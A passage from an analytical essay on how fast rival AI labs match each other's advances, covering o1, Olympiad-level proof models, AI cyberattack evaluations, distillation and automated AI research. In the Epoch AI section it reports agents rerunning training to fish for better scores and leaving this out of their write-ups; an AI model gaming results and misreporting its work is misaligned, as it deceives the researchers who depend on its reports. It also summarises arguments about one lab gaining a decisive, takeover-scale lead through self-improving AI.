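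In the high case, no lab commits the computing power for a year. Early runs give results like the DAPO group's first 30%, which look barely better than ordinary training, so each lab spends its chips on larger base models instead. Once one lab goes ahead, it needs six months to find out which of its settings are limiting the model's performance. If labs hesitated for two years instead of one, the total would be 32 months.

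*L* accounts for 12 of the 15 months between the low and high cases. The estimate therefore depends less on OpenAI's secrecy about its method than on whether rivals would have believed in the result.

Having several rivals makes a long wait less likely, because only one has to take the risk. Suppose each of five labs has a 5% chance per month of committing to this kind of training without seeing o1. If they decide independently, the chance that none does so in a year is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If the monthly chance is 1%, the chance that none does so rises to 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. The labs' decisions were not really independent, because they read the same papers and had the same reasons for doubt, so a long wait is more likely than this calculation suggests.

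The middle case looks the most plausible. Several labs had the ingredients, and Open-Reasoner-Zero later showed that a simple method was enough with a good 32-billion-parameter base model, so a wait of several years is hard to believe. But the low case requires a rival to have been training at scale before it had public evidence that this would work, and nobody has published proof of that. DeepSeek's doubts in *DeepSeekMath* and Noam Brown's story of a lab that changed course only after o1 both suggest some delay. The full copying lag would be longer in every case, because these totals only start on 12 September.

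Dated training logs and chip allocation records from before September 2024, especially DeepSeek's or Google's, would change the estimate most. If DeepSeek's undated failures with small models go back to the spring of 2024, and it had already reserved chips for a larger run, the low case would be close to the truth, and releasing o1 would have shortened OpenAI's lead by only a few weeks. If DeepSeek's chip allocation jumped in the second half of September, the release probably shortened the lead by many months.

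## July 2025 to December 2026: advances announced or restricted but not released

When OpenAI launched o1, rivals learned that the approach worked and got a model to study on the same day. From July 2025, leading labs sometimes announced what a new model could do but kept the model internal or gave it only to chosen users. How quickly others matched these models gives some evidence of how much a rival needs access to a model once it knows what the model can do.

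### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

On 19 July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school students. He said it scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reported that only 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold. Wei and Altman said OpenAI did not expect to release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months.

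o1 and R1 had learned from problems whose answers a program could check. Olympiad problems ask for proofs, which can run to several pages and need an expert to grade them. In posts quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, an online forum discussion, Wei wrote that OpenAI had gone beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards", using general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing power at answer time. Noam Brown added that new techniques had made models much better at tasks that are hard to verify. OpenAI did not describe the techniques, but it published the model's solutions. Their clipped, often ungrammatical sentences reminded readers of the chains of thought that models write after heavy reinforcement learning. One reader guessed that the style came from whatever OpenAI used to grade proofs automatically during training.

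Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, and its model had solved the same five problems (Willison, 2025). *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) gave more detail than OpenAI had. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language, and had taken two to three days to solve four of them. The 2025 model worked in ordinary language within the time limit. It explored several solutions at once and combined them. DeepMind had trained it on theorem-proving data with new reinforcement learning techniques, and also gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints. The company planned to let trusted testers use a version before selling it to subscribers.

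This was parallel invention, because both models had attempted the contest problems before either company announced a score. Google said it had delayed its announcement, as the IMO's board had asked labs to wait for official results. The companies did share a starting point, since both had been building reasoning models for months and knew the contest date. The identical scores are weak evidence that the models were equally good. One forum commenter pointed out that, for the first time in 20 years, five of the six problems had a difficulty rating of 25 or less. Models of rather different strength could therefore have solved those five and failed the sixth.

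Some of this ability was available in models that anyone could use. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes carefully written prompts that make an existing model check its proof, fix the faults and try again. The first version, posted in July, used Gemini 2.5 Pro. A version from October reports that the procedure solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Without it, choosing the best of 32 attempts gave the three models scores between 21% and 38%. Another July paper reported that Seed-Prover, a ByteDance system that writes proofs in a formal language, also solved five. OpenAI's unreleased model was therefore not as far ahead as the announcement suggested.

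### How DeepSeek matched the Olympiad models

On 27 November 2025, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek released an open-weight model that also solved five of the six problems. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), published with the model, describes the training method. The central problem was how to reward a proof when no program can confirm it, and DeepSeek solved this by training a model to grade proofs.

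DeepSeek's researchers collected 17,503 problems that asked for proofs and had a variant of their V3.2-Exp model attempt them. Mathematicians gave each attempt in a sample a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then used GRPO to train a verifier, a model that lists the faults in a proof and predicts its score. A verifier could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by predicting the right score but inventing the faults, so they trained another model to check that the faults were real. Adding this check to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's criticism from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale of 0 to 1, without making its scores less accurate.

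The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that wrote proofs. That model also had to grade its own work. Let *s* be the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* the model's own score, and *q* the quality of its self-criticism. For a correctly formatted answer:

reward = 0.76*s* + 0.24*q*(1 − |*s′* − *s*|)

If the self-criticism is of the highest quality (*q* = 1), the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
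|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model receives some reward for reporting that its proof failed but none for wrongly claiming success, so it does best by finding and fixing its own errors before it finishes. As the proofs improved, the verifier began to miss faults, so the researchers had it examine each new proof many times and used the faults confirmed by further checks as new training data. In the last two rounds of training, this automatic labelling replaced the human experts.

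DeepSeekMath-V2 matched the July models' score under easier conditions. For the hardest problems, DeepSeek started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. DeepSeek did not say it kept to the contest's time limit, and the problems had been public for four months. Its own experts graded the results. The model also scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest in which the best human scored 90.

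DeepSeek could also compare its model directly with Google's, because DeepMind's Olympiad team had published the tests it used to guide its work, in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). DeepSeekMath-V2 beat the gold-medal version of Deep Think on the easier half of the proof-writing test and was competitive on the harder half. The tests came out in November, probably too late to shape DeepSeek's training much.

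DeepSeek seems to have learned from the July announcements that the goal was achievable, and then worked out its own method. When it trained R1, it avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning, but ten months later it built its whole method around one that did. Shao and colleagues call DeepMind's unreleased model an "existence proof" that language models can verify complex proofs, although Luong and Lockhart had not said that Google's model relied on such checking. The timing also fits, because DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, which supplied the first batch of proofs, in late September, after the announcements.

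However, DeepSeek might have built a similar model by the end of the year without hearing anything from OpenAI or Google. Shao and several colleagues were already working on theorem proving before the contest, and had published DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a system for formal proofs, in April 2025. They also cite Huang and Yang's work as a sign that Gemini 2.5 Pro could check its own proofs to some extent.

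DeepSeek took 130 days to match o1, which it could test, and 131 days to match the Olympiad score, although it had no access to OpenAI's model. The two delays are not strictly comparable, because by 2025 DeepSeek was a stronger lab with its own reasoning models to build on, and the new target was a single kind of task. With access to the Olympiad model, it might have finished sooner. But withholding the product did not hold DeepSeek back for long once OpenAI and Google had announced the result. OpenAI had also indicated that the difficulty lay in rewarding work that a program cannot check.

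### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected users. Most rivals therefore could not study the model, though they could read about its ability to attack computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

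AISI's main test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It failed a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial site. Neither simulated network had anyone defending it.

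OpenAI soon matched this level. AISI published its report on GPT-5.5 on 30 April, according to Digital Today, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the hardest exercises, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that it was also the second model to complete The Last Ones.

OpenAI could not have learned this from Mythos Preview. It would have had only 23 days to plan and train a model and have AISI test it, so most of the work must have come before 7 April. AISI suggested that the two companies got there at about the same time because skill at cyberattacks increasingly arises as a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports AISI's view that the gains are not limited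 to one family of models. If AISI is right, Anthropic had no special hacking method to protect, and any lab that made its general models equally good would have got much the same result.

Twenty-three days is also a very short time at the field's current pace. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, measured by the length of the tasks they could complete. At that rate, they would grow by about 12% in 23 days. Both models were well above the trend, but companies that launch models a few times a year could easily finish three weeks apart by chance. It is unclear which model had the ability first, since the launch dates do not show when either finished training.

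Later in the year, OpenAI again gave notice before a release, saying that it could not rule out a much higher level of cyber ability, "Critical", in an upcoming model called Astra. A model at that level could, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached that level. It planned to release the model broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber functions to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

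AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December. Zero Energy is a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run with their safeguards switched off, though a setup error gave them some extra access at the start. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. OpenAI had passed the level of Mythos Preview within eight months of that model's announcement. AISI had not yet run the test on other companies' models, so the result does not show whether OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic by then. Anthropic had also made progress, with a newer version of Mythos completing both of AISI's earlier simulations.

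### How far behind the open models were

Developers of open-weight models were slower. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. The comparison uses short exercises that each test one skill and a longer exercise, The Last Ones, that tests a whole attack.

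| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short exercises | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short exercises | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI measures from one release to the next, so the full copying lag is longer. It considers the results from the simulated networks less reliable because it has only a few of them.

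Neither open model matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. AISI warns that the shorter gap does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump those two made in April 2026. If the same gap of four to seven months applied, an open model would have reached that level between August and November.

### The cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had "separately found" weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at both companies had made these discoveries in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the US government promptly. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates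 of discovery.

At roughly the same time, the two leading companies each had a secret model strong enough to find flaws in mathematics that specialists had studied for years. Neither company could have copied the other's model or trained on its outputs, because neither model was public. The announcement is therefore good evidence that the companies developed them independently.

In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described how its researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. The paper gave any lab with a strong model a reason to test that model on cryptography, and may have led OpenAI to do more of this work. But OpenAI may equally have been running such tests already,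 since both companies describe them as a routine way to learn what a model can do before release.

The statement also doesn't specify how far apart in time the two discoveries were or whether the companies found the same weaknesses. The word "separately" would be accurate whether the discoveries were nearly simultaneous or months apart. If they were months apart, one company held a large secret advantage for that time.

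Some secret advances are also more likely to become public than others. Two companies that discover the same kind of danger have a reason to coordinate and announce it jointly, while a company that alone finds something commercially useful may tell nobody. So the known examples probably overstate how often leading labs make the same advance at the same time.

The findings don't show what labs behind the leaders could do. Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the largest research budgets in the field, and their released models were near the top of every ranking. A lab six months behind might not have had a model that could find these weaknesses. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs", and they quoted the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Neither remark shows that anyone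 else had found the weaknesses.

Since 5 December, followers have known that a sufficiently strong AI model can do this and that the flaws lie outside the newer standards. They therefore have proof of feasibility and a rough direction, about as much as OpenAI revealed with its Olympiad result. They cannot easily use the leaders' products for the rest of the work, because both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

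### What followers lose without a model's outputs

Rivals cannot distil a model that a leading lab keeps to itself. The dispute over whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs was an early example of a complaint that American companies and officials now make much more broadly. In 2026 Anthropic published an account of large-scale distillation, and on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A report by IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the government help companies counter distillation, which it lists with tighter chip controls and better protection of model weights as ways to extend the American lead.

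Sources disagree on how much of the followers' speed comes from distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competing ones. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in July 2026.

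Both views come from anonymous people with a likely interest in the answer. The US government wants support for restrictions, while people close to Chinese developers would rather credit those developers' own work. The two views could also both be true, because the largest of several causes can account for less than half of an effect. Even proof of distillation on a huge scale would not show how much it helped, because an American company can count suspicious requests to its models but cannot see how a rival used the answers or how good the rival's model would have been without them.

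Controlled comparisons would be better evidence, but the few that exist support different conclusions. DeepSeek's own experiment with Qwen2.5-32B supports the official, because that model scored far higher after training on R1's outputs than after reinforcement learning alone. A developer with a small model gains a great deal from a stronger model's reasoning. DeepSeekMath-V2 supports the other side. OpenAI and Google had published only a handful of proofs from their Olympiad models, far too few to train on, and Shao and colleagues describe using proofs written by DeepSeek's own models and graded by mathematicians and a trained verifier. Earlier distillation could still have improved DeepSeek's starting model.

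How much the gap narrowed also depends on whether it is measured in months or in ability. AISI's estimate of the gap fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. But AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. At the slower rate, a lag of 6–10 months means the leading models could handle tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the open models could. At the faster rate, a lag of 4–7 months means tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. On this rough calculation, open models reached each level sooner after the leaders did, but were no closer to them in ability, at least in cyber attacks. There is therefore less narrowing for distillation to explain, though followers may have needed distillation just to keep up as the field sped up.

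If a lab kept an advance internal, followers could still distill the best model that anyone sells. They would lose the difference between that model and the secret one, which is small if the leader keeps selling models only slightly behind its own and large if it stops. The loss also depends on what other leading labs release. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, but within months outsiders could train on Gemini's instead. Similarly, limiting access to Mythos Preview gave Anthropic little protection if followers could use an equally capable OpenAI model.

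Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, used OpenAI's Olympiad model as an example of the growing number of systems that outsiders cannot access. They argue that a fast-following country that wanted to take the lead would have to steal such models soon after training instead of waiting months for a release. DeepSeek provided a counterexample for one narrow skill when it matched the model's performance on Olympiad problems without stealing or distilling it. However, DeepSeek already knew of OpenAI's result, and mathematics has unusually clear standards for judging success.

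Restricted models such as Mythos Preview could provide a better test of distillation. If open models kept following generally available models by four to seven months but took much longer to match restricted ones, access to outputs would explain much of the followers' speed. If the delays were about the same, followers would mostly be relying on their own research, published methods and the knowledge that the result is possible. The comparison is fair only if no company has an equally capable model on general sale, and GPT-5.5 may already have ruled out the April 2026 case. Anthropic's decision in November to pause general releases of new frontier models may provide a better case, as long as its competitors do not sell something equally good in the meantime.

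## 2026 onward: advances made by a lab's own automated research

DeepSeek matched OpenAI's Olympiad score in about four months without access to the model, but OpenAI had announced the score. A lab does not need to announce an advance made by its own AI systems if it uses the advance only to build its next model. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) were doing a growing share of their research.

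### Why such advances may be harder to copy

The idea behind o1 fits in a sentence: reward a language model for correct answers and let it reason for as long as that helps. A rival that believed this could put its staff and chips on one project. Agents that run experiments continuously may instead give a lab many small improvements to its data, code and training settings. If a lab finds 100 improvements that each make training 1.8% more efficient, together they make it about six times as efficient, because 1.018¹⁰⁰ ≈ 6. A former employee who tells a rival about one of them gives it only a 1.8% gain. A rival that finds 60 of them by itself becomes 2.9 times as efficient as before, but still only about half as efficient as the leader. Real improvements don't multiply this neatly, since some overlap and others work only at certain model sizes.

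The rival doesn't need the same 100 improvements, though. DAPO was developed without the details DeepSeek had left out of its report, and it still passed DeepSeek's score with five changes of its own. A collection of small improvements may therefore be hard to copy but easier to match with different ones.

Rivals also cannot test a lab's way of working as they could test o1. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) mentions teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Coding agents became so good at fixing these problems that attendance fell, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This saves OpenAI's researchers time, but a customer couldn't detect it by using the resulting model. Even if the next model is much better, rivals can't tell whether the improvement came from agents, data, chips or a new idea.

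Anthropic treats this kind of information as valuable to competitors. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, rivals could use the information once they had it, and the lead depends on their not knowing the method rather than on the method being hard to follow.

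Fewer people may also need to know about an advance. OpenAI named 21 "foundational contributors" to o1, and many others helped turn it into a product. In October 2026, its agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). With that much help, a few people could run a project that once needed a large team, so fewer people would be able to take the method to a rival.

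An improvement in automated research can speed up the search for the next one. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a rather vague prompt. OpenAI's staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the initial training of that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents. This evidence is early and partly anecdotal. If the trend continues, a lab six months ahead would spend those months working with better automated researchers than its rivals have.

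### Earlier arguments about the leader's advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether one AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. He compared the gap between the leader and its nearest follower with the time AI would take to rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. For earlier strategic technologies, such as nuclear weapons and satellites, the gap was typically a few months to a few years. If the rise took days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before anyone else began. If it took decades, several projects would go through it together. A rise lasting months could go either way.

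Bostrom expressed the speed of the rise as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement is the first divided by the second. While people do most of the work, optimisation power grows slowly. Once the AI does most of it, every improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, and the leader gets further ahead unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. Bostrom allowed that ideas reach followers and that secrecy slows their spread.

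Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in a 2019 post, "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage", that a slow rise could also give one project such a lead. He accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's expectation of something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At that speed, a short lead contains a lot of progress. If a country with technology 30 years ahead could once have overpowered the others, the equivalent lead would be only three years at 10 times the speed and about four months at 100 times. AI projects could plausibly be that far apart.

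Kokotajlo later added a note that his original argument contained a big mistake. One weakness in this kind of reasoning is that the followers speed up too. If they also work 10 times as fast, they close a three-year gap in about four months, so a leader cannot count on its lead lasting as long as it would have in a slower period.

In January 2025, weeks after OpenAI announced o3, the independent writer Gwern Branwen explained why a lab might stop selling its best models. He wrote that much of the point of a model like o1 was to produce training data for the next one. When the model solves a hard problem after many wrong turns, its developer can cut them out and train a successor on the clean solution. The successor begins with better guesses, so it solves harder problems and produces better data. DeepMind's Go programs had improved through a similar cycle, and players never saw the half-trained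 versions. Branwen was mildly surprised that OpenAI had offered customers o1-pro, a costlier version of o1, when it could have used the chips to train o3.

DeepSeek did something like this when it trained V3-Base on about 600,000 of its own correct reasoning samples, so the method works. Other readers asked Branwen where the feedback would come from on tasks whose answers no program can check. DeepSeek has since trained a verifier for mathematical proofs, which is one answer, but few other fields have such clear standards. Branwen's suggestion that outsiders would not see the intermediate models has proved only partly true. OpenAI still sells models at or near the top of the rankings, because sales pay for chips and a lab that stops selling loses its customers to competitors. But in October 2026 it published mathematical results from an internal model, so it does hold some models back.

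*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes what might happen if labs kept AI systems for their own use. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive workers in an AI company, so a company gains most by automating them first. The leading lab then has the best automated researchers and extends its lead, which the report calls "winner takes all". That lab may reduce its outside sales to gain a competitive advantage. In the report's scenario, this ends in an "intelligence explosion" inside one company, which gathers economic and political power without anyone outside noticing.

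In April 2025, Stix and colleagues acknowledged that little was publicly known about how labs used AI internally, and they had no measurements of how much it sped up a lab's work. Several such measurements appeared over the next year and a half.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's research and development work led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
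| OpenAI's agents: success on delegated research tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI's agents: success on delegated research tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-defined tasks | 1 (historical rate) | 1.9 (METR's estimate, autumn 2026) |

The two companies count different things. Anthropic says Claude "led" a task if Claude did most of it from a broad prompt, with a person supervising. Anthropic weights tasks by the time people would spend on them, and relies partly on ratings from Claude. OpenAI counts how often agents finished a task without anyone stepping in, but only among tasks researchers chose to give them. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

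OpenAI's average also combines very different results. Its second *Research acceleration* report, from November, is subtitled "The jagged frontier". Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. In September OpenAI had announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

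METR tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, which none of these figures measures. METR staff spent 11 weeks reading internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They found that the models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

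Anthropic was also unsure how much AI had sped up its own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the company's public report in August described a significant speed-up that fell short of doubling the pace of research. A private version gave a central estimate just under two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A competitor without this data would have great difficulty telling whether Anthropic was moving at 1.4 times its old speed or twice as fast.

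These numbers are modest by Bostrom's standard. At double the pace, a rise that would have taken several years would still take years, leaving time for several labs to go through it together. The figures also mostly concern work with a clear measure of success. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to tackle the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. By autumn 2026, then, agents were good at carrying out and refining ideas but much weaker at finding important ones.

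### Epoch AI's test of rediscovery

Epoch AI tested whether AI agents with no information about an advance that people had recently made could rediscover it. A follower is in the same position when its rival keeps a method secret.

The advance was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, which *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced in January. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model a single number for each attempt. If a program fails its tests, GRPO discourages every token in it, including the lines that were right. SDPO also uses the error message. It works as follows:

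1. The model writes an attempt, and a program returns an error message or other comment on it.
2. The same model looks at its attempt again with the comment in view, and gives every token a new probability.
3. Training moves the model's original predictions, made without the comment, towards these better-informed ones.

The model therefore acts as its own teacher and needs neither a stronger model nor a separate reward model to learn which parts of the attempt went wrong.

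*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to each invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing baseline. Each model got 3,000 chip-hours, about 3% of what DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used. The agents had no internet access, and neither model had seen the SDPO paper. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

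Sol improved on the baseline, apparently by combining known methods. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar running times, the share fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not help. The longer report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), puts Fable 5's share of SDPO's gain at 2%.

Both agents then overstated what they had done. They repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A lab using such agents would have to check every claimed improvement, which would reduce the speed it hoped to gain.

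While Epoch AI was finishing the study, both companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It had searched the starting code for SDPO's name but did not credit the method. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but dropped the attempt after several experiments went badly. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper.

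| | Had not seen SDPO | Knew of SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | GPT-5.6 Sol: 15% of the gain; Fable 5: 2% | Fable 5 with the paper supplied: below the original score |
| Newer models | Not possible to test | GPT-6 Astra: best score, below the original; Fable 5.1: tried SDPO and gave up |

In the top left and bottom right of the table, a model that knew the method beat two that didn't, which suggests that disclosure helps a lot, although the models also differ in general ability. Astra might have done better than Sol even if nobody had published SDPO. Testing a newer model without the knowledge would settle this, but the newer models had already learned it. Fable 5 with and without the paper is a cleaner comparison because the model stays the same.

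The right-hand column also shows a limit to how much disclosure helps. Every model there had information about what to build, but none matched the people who had built it first. Fable 5.1's failure resembles the DAPO group's poor first attempt at DeepSeek's published method, though that group kept working on it. In terms of the estimate for o1, a paper reduces the time needed to find an approach, but most of the work of getting it to function remains.

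Epoch AI's experiment tested one method and gave each agent one budget, so it cannot measure how much secrecy helps in general. A useful extension would be to tell one agent how large a gain people had achieved, but not how they achieved it, and compare its results with those of an agent that was told nothing. The difference would measure how much it helps to know that such a gain is possible.

AI systems are getting better at using published methods. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that they reproduced results in one benchmark about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated it 15 months later. If agents become very good at repeating published work but stay poor at rediscovering unpublished work, followers will catch up faster with whatever a leader publishes, and the leader will lose more by publishing.

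### What a lag is worth

A lag in months says little about power unless one also knows how much progress fits into a month. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. In other words, a developer can reach a given level of ability with about a sixth of the computing power that it needed a year earlier. Let *L* now be the whole copying lag in years, and let *s* be the leader's speed compared with this normal rate. During the lag the leader makes *sL* years' worth of normal progress, so its advantage in efficiency is:

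advantage = 6^(*sL*)

A follower that is four months behind at the normal speed of progress needs 6^(1/3), or about 1.8, times as much computing power to get the same result. A follower that is a year behind needs six times as much, or 6² = 36 times as much if progress runs at double speed.

| Copying lag | Normal speed | 1.4 times normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
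| 7 months | 2.8 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 12 months | 6 | 12 | 36 |

The same period of secrecy gains a lab more as its research speeds up. In the middle case, keeping o1 unreleased would have added roughly seven months to rivals' delay. At the normal speed of research, a seven-month lead would be worth a factor of 2.8 in computing power, which a richer rival could make up by buying more chips. At double speed the factor would be 8, which few companies could afford.

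These figures can mislead in two ways. A lab with a 36-fold advantage in efficiency does not have a model 36 times as capable, because ability typically grows slowly with computing power. The table also holds the lag fixed while the leader speeds up, which is the weak point in Kokotajlo's argument. It is safer to count the gap in years of normal progress. If the gap is *G* at the start, and the follower's speed is *f*, then after *t* years it has become:

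gap = *G* + (*s* − *f*)*t*

The leader's advantage depends on how much faster it works than the follower. Suppose the follower starts four months behind, which is a factor of 1.8. If the leader works at double speed for a year and the follower at normal speed, the gap grows from a third of a year of normal-speed progress to one and a third years, a factor of 11. If the follower works at 1.5 times normal speed, the factor is about 4.5. If both work at double speed, the factor stays at 1.8 and the lag shrinks to two months.

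AISI's cyber results look more like the last case, since open models are fewer months behind the leaders but no closer in ability. But the developers of those open models could use the leaders' released models and see what those models could do, and they could do neither with an advance that a lab kept internal.

### What could keep the lead small

The most direct limit on *s* is computing power. An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the training run may still take a week on thousands of chips. If agents make a share *p* of the research process *k* times as fast and leave the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by:

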